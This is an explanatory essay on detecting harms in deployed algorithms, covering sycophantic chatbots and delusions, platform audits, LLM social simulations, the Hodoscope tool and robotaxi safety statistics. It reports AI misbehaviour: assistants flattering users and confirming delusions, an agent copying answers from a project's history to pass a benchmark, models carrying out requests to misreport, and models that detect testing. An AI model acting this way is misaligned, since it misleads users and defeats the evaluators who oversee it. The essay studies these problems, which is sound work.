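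Suppose a man asks whether to put his savings into a weak business idea. The main reward signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. A second signal rewards a thumbs-up from the user, which the honest answer has a 50% chance of getting and the flattering one 90%. If only the main signal counts, the model learns to be honest. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer averages 0.70 and the honest one 0.65, so the model learns to flatter. The man rates the answer that evening but loses his savings months later, when he is unlikely to go back and change the rating.

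People may prefer flattery even when they can compare it with alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled assistants: one that agreed with them, one that was neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the one that agreed. This group tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice.

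Users had changed a chatbot's behaviour before. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay on Twitter, a chatbot that wrote like a teenager and learned from the people it talked to. Some of them set out to make it offensive, partly by telling it to repeat what they wrote, and it was soon posting racist messages. Microsoft withdrew it within a day. The company had tested Tay before release but had not prepared for this kind of coordinated abuse. These users acted deliberately and anyone could read Tay's posts, whereas people who gave ChatGPT a thumbs-up were probably just pleased with an answer and had no way of knowing how their ratings would affect the answers other people got.

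### Rare harm among hundreds of millions of users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the percentages of users who showed signs of serious distress, which are given in the table. The numbers of people are calculated from the 800 million weekly users that Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reported for ChatGPT that month.

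| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people are in more than one row, so the numbers can't be added together. At these rates, a one-week trial with 500 users would probably include nobody with signs of psychosis or mania, and a company could easily conclude that the problem didn't exist.

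The true numbers could be much lower or higher. OpenAI warned that it has to tolerate some false alarms from its detection system to find enough of the real cases. As in the counts of social bots, false alarms can outnumber real cases when real cases are rare. If the system wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, those users would make up most of the 0.07% in the first row. The system also can't count people who never mention their symptoms to ChatGPT.

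Among 800 million people, many will have a mental health crisis in any given week whatever software they use, so even perfect figures wouldn't show that ChatGPT had made anyone ill. To estimate its effect, researchers would need a baseline, such as the rate of the same signs among similar people who don't use it, and would have to allow for people who turn to it because they are already in distress. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, daily users of AI had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. That could mean that AI makes people depressed, that depressed people use it more, or both.

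OpenAI also reported that an update to its newer model, GPT-5, had made the assistant's answers safer. In difficult conversations about mental health, clinicians found 39% fewer undesired answers than with GPT-4o. On an automated test, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% with the previous GPT-5 to 92%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that staff built this test around cases that existing models handled badly. The second comparison therefore overstates the improvement.

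### Whether chatbots cause delusions

In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. Doctors and journalists have since described many cases in which a chatbot encouraged someone's belief in a conspiracy or a divine mission. UCSF (2026) described one patient who had no history of psychosis but was short of sleep, took prescribed stimulants and was inclined to magical thinking. Her chatbot told her that she was not crazy. She might have become ill anyway, or the chatbot might have brought on her illness sooner or made it more severe.

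Hospital records give some idea of how often doctors notice such cases. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026 and found 28 whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use. Seventeen of them were having their first psychotic episode, a much higher proportion than among psychotic patients who had used AI for ordinary purposes. But most of the 28 had been in psychiatric hospital before, and the researchers judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases and had amplified existing symptoms in 18.

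All but four of the cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. This is weak evidence against that model, because by then many more people were using chatbots and doctors had begun to ask about them. Bergson and colleagues also note that their rate, 0.013% of patients, is close to OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. The similarity means little because one figure counts patients over more than three years and the other counts messages.

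A Danish study of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients found 38 with documented harm linked to chatbot use, most often delusions, suicidal thoughts or self-harm, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. The study did not show that chatbots had caused the harm. Østergaard, who co-wrote it, said in Aarhus University's *New research* that greater awareness among staff probably explained part of the rise in recorded cases, but that many more cases had probably gone unrecorded.

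*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers about 391,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported such experiences. About half of them discussed pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), an analysis of similar logs, 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion, compared with 15.3% of the users'. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which chatbots had no influence on users. This supports a feedback loop, but only among people already known to have been harmed. Something outside the conversation, such as lack of sleep, might also have driven both the beliefs and the chat.

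Such a loop doesn't require the user to be irrational. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, found this in simulations of people who weigh evidence perfectly. A simpler example uses Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a belief:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance if it is false)

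A woman thinks there is a 1% chance that her neighbours are spying on her, or odds of 1 to 99. She assumes that a chatbot would agree with her 90% of the time if she were right and 30% of the time if she were wrong, so each agreement triples the odds. After it agrees with her about five pieces of evidence that she thinks are separate, the odds are 243 to 99, or a 71% chance. But if the chatbot agrees with everyone, its agreement is not evidence, and she should still think the chance is 1%. Her reasoning is sound apart from her assumption about the chatbot, which she can't check without seeing what it tells other people.

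Researchers can't ethically try to induce psychosis, so randomised experiments have tested milder effects. Ibrahim's team assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none, for three weeks. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day. By the end, people with the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, though they spent as much time with other people. The difference is small, but random assignment makes it better evidence of cause and effect than the hospital records.

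Chatbots probably worsen some people's delusions, since the logs show them behaving in ways psychiatrists would expect to be harmful. There is much less evidence that they make healthy people psychotic, and no good estimate of how often either happens. However, *The Parallel Consultation*, a review from August 2026, concludes that the evidence cannot establish even that chatbots make psychosis worse.

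### Studying conversations in bulk

Users have far more conversations with a chat assistant than the company's staff could read, and many would object if staff tried. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to have its assistant, Claude, do most of the reading. For each conversation, a language model notes features such as the topic, leaving out private details. Software turns each note into a list of numbers, so that similar notes have similar numbers, and uses these to sort the notes into groups. A model then writes a title and summary for each group and arranges the groups into broader categories for an analyst to explore.

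Before the analyst sees anything, Clio discards groups that come from too few people or conversations. A model then checks the remaining summaries and removes any that contain private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might still extract private information from such a system. When Anthropic investigates abuse, it skips the minimum group size and the final check, and a few authorised employees can trace results to accounts and read flagged conversations.

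In a test on almost 20,000 invented conversations, Clio put 94% into the right category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic used Clio to look for problems that nobody had predicted, including after releasing a model that could operate a computer. Clio also found many accounts requesting search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation.

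Clio would be less likely to discover sycophancy by itself. If it groups conversations by topic, a flattering answer about a business plan will end up beside an honest one. Clio also drops groups below a minimum size, which can hide rare harms. If the assistant confirms someone's delusion in 76 of 100,000 conversations, and those conversations are spread over several topics, each group may be too small to keep. Analysts therefore need to look at many more conversations and have some idea of what they are looking for.

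Sharma and colleagues used Clio to analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations in which Claude could disempower people by distorting their beliefs, making moral judgements for them or taking over their personal decisions. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the risk in the rest from "none" to "severe".

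They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Claude usually contributed by agreeing with what the user already believed, and rarely by making something up. In some conversations, it wrote "CONFIRMED" in response to claims of surveillance, and the user went on to make larger claims. A moderate or severe risk of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and regretted it at once.

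In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when people had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. Thumbs-down ratings can therefore reveal harms that people recognise, but a person who has been misled may well leave a thumbs-up.

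These rates are approximate. The ratings were within one level of human judgements more than 95% of the time, but the scale had four levels, so "moderate" and "severe" counted as a match. Sharma and colleagues also saw each conversation in isolation, so they usually couldn't tell what the person did afterwards. Still, OpenAI could have used a similar method on its A/B test before the April 2025 launch to compare how often the old and new versions endorsed bad plans.

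### The four dates

| Event | Sycophancy in the April 2025 update | Delusions linked to chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| First recorded sign | Shortly before the launch on 24 April 2025, when testers said the model felt slightly off | Unclear, though most of the Vanderbilt cases date from after May 2024 |
| Public warning | 2023, in research on training with human feedback | 2023, by Østergaard |
| Cause established | In part, on 2 May 2025, in OpenAI's second account | Not established |
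| Remedy that worked | About 29 April 2025, when OpenAI finished restoring the previous version | None confirmed |

OpenAI withdrew the update within five days and gave a plausible explanation in just over a week, though outsiders cannot check it. Facebook took almost two years to establish part of the cause of its feed problem, and longer to finish reducing the weight of angry reactions. Both companies had given more weight to favourable numbers than to their own staff's doubts. But the flattery was easier to spot, because anyone could recognise it in a single answer and post a picture of it, while no single post could show that Facebook's ranking rewarded anger. OpenAI could also return to a recent version, and no publishers had yet built their businesses around the new one.

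How quickly people noticed a problem also depended on how suddenly the assistant changed. Restoring the previous version removed the sudden increase in flattery, but staff had worried about sycophancy in GPT-4o before the update. GPT-4o also accounted for 81% of the chats in the logs of delusional spirals, although the researchers could not identify which model nine of the 19 people had used. People are less likely to notice a gradual change. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated Claude conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose over several months in 2025, and they could not determine why.

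## Ways of observing a system from outside and before release

The company that runs a chat assistant can search millions of conversations for signs of problems. Outsiders can see only the output they receive themselves or that other people agree to share. Most of their methods for learning more come from tests for racial discrimination.

An algorithm audit tests a system from outside by varying its inputs and recording its outputs. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed testing online platforms in much the same way as researchers test for discrimination. In the 1970s economists at the US housing department began testing whether landlords discriminated by race. In a later version, researchers send employers equivalent CVs, randomly assigning each the name Emily or Lakisha. If the CVs with the name Emily get more replies, the name is the likely reason.

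Sandvig and colleagues gave the example of an emergent problem on YouTube. In 2012 some women gained viewers by marking their videos as "responses" to popular ones and using pictures of their cleavage as thumbnails. YouTube's algorithm presumably treated the label as a sign that the videos were related, so it could recommend the responses to people who had just watched a political story. A single recommendation like this might have many causes, and the researchers argued that only systematic testing would show whether there was a pattern.

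### From reading code to inventing users

Sandvig and colleagues described five kinds of audit. The most direct is to read the code. American Airlines once ran a reservation system that listed flights by many airlines but favoured American's. In 1984 US regulators made such systems disclose their ranking criteria. Code is harder to interpret now. Programmers who read the public part of Reddit's ranking code disagreed about what it did, and investigators fed data into it to find out.

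Researchers can also ask volunteers to donate a record of what they searched for and saw, then compare the records. This shows what real people encounter, but not why. If poorer people get worse search results, the search engine may be treating them differently, or they may be searching for different things. People may also refuse to share anything about their health or finances. Asking volunteers to recall what they saw is less reliable, because they forget or misreport it, so Sandvig and colleagues suggested having software save the pages automatically.

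In a scraping audit, a program repeatedly requests pages from a platform and saves the results, so the auditor doesn't need volunteers. A journalist at The Atlantic used this method to find that Netflix sorted films into 76,897 categories. Scraping works well for information that everyone can see, but reveals little about personalised feeds.

Researchers can study personalisation by inventing users, known as sock puppets. They create accounts that differ in one respect, such as which politicians they follow. Software then operates each account according to a script and records what the platform shows it. If the accounts consistently see different things, that difference between them is the likely cause. Sock puppets also let researchers test subjects that volunteers might not want to discuss, such as having HIV. But the results can mislead researchers if no real person behaves like the script.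 For example, a program that always clicks on the first recommendation shows only what would happen to a person who did the same.

In a crowdsourced audit, researchers pay people to carry out their instructions instead of using automated accounts. This costs more, but Sandvig and colleagues considered it the most promising design, partly because platforms' rules and US computer crime law were less likely to forbid it.

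These audits record what a platform shows people, but they don't measure how it affects them. To measure that, researchers have to change what people see. One way is to have volunteers install a browser extension that alters the page as it loads. The researchers randomly choose whose pages to alter and then survey everyone, as Piccardi and colleagues did when they moved hostile posts on X. This method doesn't require the platform's help, but it does require programming skills, money and willing participants, as Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*. Extensions also usually miss what people read in phone apps.

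A company that cooperates with researchers can change the ranking itself for a random group of users, on all their devices. This gives the best evidence of how a ranking affects individuals. But the researchers depend on the company to tell them what else it changed, a weakness of the Facebook experiments in 2020. The company can also refuse unless the law requires access, and Li and colleagues say cooperation has become harder to get.

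Whichever method researchers use, the result may soon be out of date. In a later work also called *Auditing Algorithms*, Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) note that the material algorithms select changes constantly and is short-lived. An audit that finds nothing wrong in March is weak evidence about the version a company releases in April.

### What YouTube recommends and what viewers choose

Critics have long said that YouTube's recommendations lead people to extreme videos. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier studies had conflicting results. Audits found that the recommendations led accounts that blindly followed them to politically biased videos, but records of real viewers showed no average increase in radical viewing over time. Neither kind of study could show what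 a person would have watched without the recommendations.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues set out to make that comparison. From the browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans, they selected 125 YouTube viewing histories, 93 of them heavy in far-right videos. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One of them, the control, then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed fixed rules:

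- One always chose the top video in the sidebar.
- One chose at random from the first 30 videos in the sidebar.
- One chose at random from the first 15 videos on the homepage.

The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel, with higher scores further to the right. They then calculated:

viewer's preference = score of the control's videos − score of the rule-following account's videos

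Suppose the control's videos average 0.18 and the rule-following account's average 0.10, on a scale where anything above 0.16 counts as far right. An ordinary audit would measure only the 0.10, and the auditor would correctly report that YouTube recommends right-wing videos to this person. But the person's own choices were further right, so following the recommendations would have made their viewing more moderate.

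The study found this on average, whichever rule the account followed. The difference was small for centrists and largest for people who watched the most far-right videos. An additional test with far-left viewers gave similar results. In another experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist had watched. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though a few were still on the homepage after 90.

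These results are good evidence that YouTube's recommendations in early 2023 did not push the average viewer towards extremes. They don't show that earlier critics were wrong, because YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 and said this had cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. Nobody outside the company can recreate the older version to test it.

The method also treats whatever the real person watched as their preference. But people find many videos through recommendations, and if these had gradually changed someone's taste, the calculation would count the change as the viewer's own preference. Real viewers also don't choose at random. Someone looking for extreme videos can pick the most extreme of the 30 in the sidebar. The study therefore shows where the recommendations lead by themselves, but it shows much less about how an algorithm and a willing viewer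 influence each other over several years.

### Experiments on people before a technology spreads

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, discusses auditing as a diagnostic tool. An audit needs an existing system, so researchers who want to anticipate problems have to observe something else, such as a small group of people using an early or simplified version of the technology.

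*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine acts for them. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple program do it.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
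|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each result | 95% |
| A program that followed rules | Specified what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest examples | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The first experiment had 597 participants. In a second, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the percentages among those who did were very similar. The researchers argue that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without having to spell it out.

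The 15% figure may overstate the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so the study classed anyone who left it near the middle without much thought as a partial cheat. The main findings held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported rolls instead, but a careless middle setting would have raised those too. But the dial can't explain the drop from 95% to 75%, because those participants had to write out each false report.

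In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a language model. In the die-rolling task, they asked both to cheat about equally often. Across this task and one about reporting income for tax, humans carried out about 25–40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, while the models carried out about 60–95%. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions. This would be hard to use widely because developers would have to write a separate ban for every task.

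Participants could win at most 60 cents by lying about the die, and the models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the percentages are a poor forecast of fraud in offices. The comparison between the programs is more useful because it can show a company, before it sells either one, that a profit dial leads to more cheating than explicit rules.

In *The science fiction science method* (Nature, 2025), Rahwan, Azim Shariff and Jean-François Bonnefon proposed going further by simulating technologies that do not exist yet. Researchers would randomly assign people to different versions of a future with the technology and measure their attitudes and behaviour. If this worked, it would ease the Collingridge dilemma by providing evidence of harm while the technology was still easy to change.

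The proposal acknowledges that many experimenters would doubt such results. People may behave differently after an hour with an imagined technology than after living with it for years, and the real version may be quite unlike the simulated one. It suggests restricting the method to suitable technologies and making the experiments more immersive.

Criticism of the Moral Machine, an earlier project by the three and others, illustrates the difficulty. The website asked millions of people whom a driverless car should kill in an unavoidable crash, for example an old person or a young one. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected in Nature in 2020 that the site had forced people to choose, and found that most people chose to treat everyone equally when given that option.

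The Moral Machine was a study of moral opinions, not a forecast, but its dilemmas hardly resemble the trouble that robotaxis have caused. In San Francisco, cars blocked the streets because too many of them requested help at once. Researchers can only simulate problems they have thought of, and the city's dispatchers and fire crews were best placed to think of this one.

### Simulated societies

Simulations can reveal effects that appear only when people or programs react to one another, as the pricing simulations did. Simulating a social network is harder because it requires a model of how people behave. Researchers used to write simple rules for that behaviour, and many now use language models instead.

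In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a network of 500 simulated users. They gave each user a persona, a written description based on a real person's answers to a US election survey. At each step, a language model decided whether one of the users would write a post about the news, repost something or follow someone. Each user's feed contained five posts from accounts they followed and five widely reposted ones from other accounts.

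After 10,000 steps, the users had largely separated by party, and only about 8% of follows crossed party lines. The most popular tenth of users had at least three-quarters of all followers. More partisan users tended to have more followers, but the correlation was weak (0.11).

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies:

- A chronological feed spread attention much more evenly, but strengthened the link between extreme views and popularity.
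- Promoting posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning weakened that link and raised cross-party follows to about 13%, but it concentrated attention on fewer posts.
- Showing fewer popular posts reduced inequality without bringing the parties together.
- Promoting opponents' posts, hiding follower and repost counts, and hiding biographies all made little difference to the network.

Larooij and Törnberg concluded that the problems may come from the way networks grow through reposting, rather than from ranking algorithms. They describe their basic network as having no recommendation algorithm, but half of each feed consisted of widely reposted posts, and selecting posts this way is a simple form of recommendation. The chronological version is better evidence for their conclusion, because the parties stayed apart even without that selection.

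But simulated people may not behave like real ones, and this can affect the results. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, used the same kind of simulation but removed a few statements from the personas, such as whom the person loved or hated, which party they supported and how they had voted. The simulated users still had an ideology and opinions about which issues were important. They were no longer almost completely separated by party, and their share of cross-party ties was close to that in real Twitter networks.

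Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the personas made politics too prominent. People answer survey questions about both parties even if they rarely think about either. Once an answer is in the persona, it acts as a constant instruction to the language model. No version of the personas matched all the real-world figures, so the new result is not a reliable picture of society either. But it seriously weakens the argument that reposting alone drives the parties apart, because much of the separation came from a few sentences in the personas.

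Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma using personas. Reformatting the same persona description changed how often one model cooperated by 76 percentage points, but changed another's rate by only 1 point. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) paired each human participant with a simulated counterpart that saw the same information, and found that models had trouble reproducing how people changed their minds. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) reports that many researchers check only whether simulated behaviour looks plausible.

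In a more demanding check, Li and colleagues showed 13,835 simulated users feeds of 40 real tweets and tried several ways of interesting them in reliable news. Adding news posts increased engagement with news, as it had in an earlier study of real people. Moving two added posts near the top had a much larger effect. It raised news's share of the simulated users' likes, comments and other actions from 1% to about 41%, although the two posts made up only 5% of the feed. Li and colleagues had no human results to compare with this figure, and real readers would probably be less easily influenced. They recommend using simulations to decide which ideas to test on people, and the evidence doesn't support using them for more than that.

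### Searching without a list of faults

OpenAI released its flattering update partly because none of its launch tests measured flattery. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool for finding faults that nobody has thought to test for. It compares groups of AI agents, such as different models working on the same tasks, and highlights what one group does unusually often.

Software first divides the record of each agent's work into single actions, such as running a command. A language model summarises each action and its apparent purpose, leaving out details of the task, so that two agents looking for a function in different programs get similar summaries. The software then converts the summaries into numbers and places them on a flat map, with similar actions close together. For each point on the map, it calculates:

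difference = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

Areas with a high difference are red on the map. A person clicks on some of the points there and reads what the agents did.

Zhong and colleagues used Hodoscope on records from Commit0, a test in which agents have to rewrite code that has been removed from a project. The map showed that one model, MiniMax-M2.5, was unusually likely to look through the project's history. The history still contained the original code, and the model was copying it. After the test's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

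The researchers scored the tool by counting how many actions a person would have to read, in the order the tool suggested, before reaching a clear case of cheating. They compared this with the number a person would have to read in random order.

| Test | Actions read with Hodoscope | Actions read in random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 29 |

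The improvement is large, but the scoring made the search easier than it would be in practice. Zhong and colleagues already knew which group contained the cheating and counted only the actions in that group. Someone looking for an unknown fault would have to search every group and not know when to stop.

A person still has to judge the results, because unusual behaviour isn't necessarily bad. A model may have a different way of finding bugs, and most of the reverts between Wikipedia's bots were routine maintenance. Language models can't yet be trusted with this judgement. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent looking up the answer in a project's history, it called this "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit. Adding examples of cheating to the instructions helped weaker models detect it but made the strongest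 model tested less accurate, possibly because it relied too much on those examples.

Hodoscope can also miss a fault that is very rare or equally common in every group. A similar comparison of ChatGPT before and after the April 2025 update might have revealed the increase in flattery, but not the flattery that was already there.

### When a test differs from use

A test may miss a fault if its conditions are too unlike those in which people will use the system. Cherep and colleagues cite an experiment by Raffin and colleagues on programs that control simulated walking robots. Simple programs that ignored the robot's sensors scored about as well on standard tests as complicated ones that had learned to use them. When the researchers made the sensor readings less accurate, the learned programs did much worse, while the simple ones kept working.

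A manufacturer can also deliberately make a product behave differently during a test. US regulators used to test new cars mainly in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers at a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

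In 2013 engineers from West Virginia University, working for a research group called the International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two of the cars were Volkswagens. Both had passed in the laboratory, but on the road one of them, a Jetta, emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. The engineers could show that the cars behaved differently on the road, but could not explain why.

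They published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and updated the software that winter, but California's regulator tested the cars again and found that they still emitted too much. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, about seven years after the first of these cars went on sale in the United States. By then about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

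Volkswagen designed the deception, so it was not an emergent problem. But road tests would have exposed an accidental difference between laboratory and road emissions just as well, and the regulator ran its own tests of the repair, which kept Volkswagen from closing the case with an update that didn't work. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested, so their good behaviour before release is weaker evidence of how they will behave afterwards.

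## How much observation it takes to notice a problem

How soon people can notice a problem in a deployed system depends mainly on how often the harm happens. In Rahwan's example, one carmaker's driverless cars kill twice as many pedestrians as its rivals' cars. Cars kill pedestrians so rarely per mile that a fleet like Waymo's would have to drive for about 20 years before a count of deaths could reliably show the difference.

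### Counting pedestrian deaths

The baseline for this calculation is the rate at which human drivers kill pedestrians. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026) projects that US drivers killed 6,732 pedestrians in 2025 while driving 3,311 billion miles. That is 2.03 deaths per billion miles, down from 2.20 in 2024.

Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars drives far enough that ordinary cars would kill nine pedestrians on average. The actual number of deaths will vary by luck, and the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, gives the chance of each result. A fleet exactly as safe as ordinary cars would kill 12 or more about one time in five, so 12 deaths would be weak evidence of a fault. If an investigator waits for 15 deaths before raising an alarm, they will wrongly report a fault in such a fleet 4% of the time, which is within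 the 5% that researchers conventionally accept.

She also wants the alarm to go off when something is wrong. A fleet with twice the usual death rate would kill 18 people on average over the same distance, and would reach 15 deaths about 79% of the time. Statisticians call this chance the test's power and usually aim for 80%. Over shorter distances, the results of good and bad fleets overlap too much to tell them apart reliably.

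| Deaths expected at the baseline | Deaths needed for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a doubling | Miles driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 3% | 39% | 1.5 billion |
| 6 | 11 | 4% | 65% | 3.0 billion |
| 9 | 15 | 4% | 79% | 4.4 billion |

The last column is the number of expected deaths divided by 2.03 deaths per billion miles. Waymo reports driving over 4 million miles a week, and at 4 million a week it would take 21 years to reach 4.4 billion. Its driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026, a distance over which ordinary drivers would have killed about 0.5 pedestrians on average. Zero deaths or one death over that distance would therefore be almost no evidence of whether Waymo's cars killed pedestrians at twice the ordinary rate.

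In Rahwan's example, driverless cars have also eliminated 90% of fatal accidents. If pedestrian deaths had fallen by the same proportion, the baseline would be a tenth as high and the test would take 44 billion miles. But driverless cars would presumably be everywhere by then, and a carmaker with 5% of American traffic would cover that distance in just over three months. With either baseline, about 18 pedestrians would have died instead of nine by the time the test was likely to detect the doubling.

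These figures are approximate because the baseline covers the whole country. According to NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026), 84% of pedestrian deaths in 2024 happened in urban areas, where robotaxis mostly drive. A baseline for those areas would probably be higher, which would shorten the wait. Jackson and colleagues would also like to compare deaths with the distance people walk, but nobody collects good national data on that.

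With so few deaths, it also matters which ones the investigator counts, because three or four doubtful cases could decide whether a fleet reaches 15 deaths. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). In October a Tesla hit and killed a man crossing a Californian freeway. The Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026) reports that the driver said the car was driving itself, and that a second vehicle had apparently hit the pedestrian too. An investigator can count or exclude such cases, but she has to treat human drivers' crashes the same way.

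### When nobody has died

The simplest case is a fleet that has had no deaths. If three deaths are expected, the chance of having none is e⁻³, or about 5%. So after n miles without a death, an investigator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ n deaths per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Road crashes in the United States killed 1.10 people per 100 million miles driven in 2025, according to Smart Cities Dive. A self-driving fleet would need to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show that it was no more dangerous than human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. If the cars did kill people at that rate, estimating the rate to within 20% would take the same fleet about 400 years, or 8.8 billion miles.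 Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars' safety by test driving before release. They added that safer cars are harder to prove safe because there are fewer failures to count.

Waymo's recorded mileage is now almost equal to the shortest of these distances. But the company does not report deaths separately because, it says, it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

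### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a comparison of injuries by type of road user, covering driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta up to June 2026. The totals in the last row are calculated from the published rates.

| Crashes that injured someone | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
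| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| All types | 1,023 | 182 | −82% |

Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Its pedestrian crashes are further below the baseline than its crashes as a whole, the opposite of the pattern in Rahwan's example. Luck can't explain the gap between Waymo's 7 pedestrian crashes and the baseline of 93, because a fleet that has 7 might have averaged anything from about 3 to 14 in the long run. Among the common types of crash, rear-end collisions improved least. Waymo had 88, and human drivers would have had 169.

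The expected numbers come from police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts them to give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most and to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would be between 60 and 70, still far more than 7.

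*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. The researchers read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024. Companies had to report even trivial bumps, but human drivers don't, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

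Dividing those crashes by road user left little evidence about each group. One crash involved a pedestrian, which gave a rate 76% below the human one, but the result was compatible with anything from 97% fewer crashes to 69% more. Three involved cyclists, slightly more than expected. On that evidence, a fleet with an excellent overall record could still have been worse than human drivers for cyclists, though Waymo's later figures make this unlikely.

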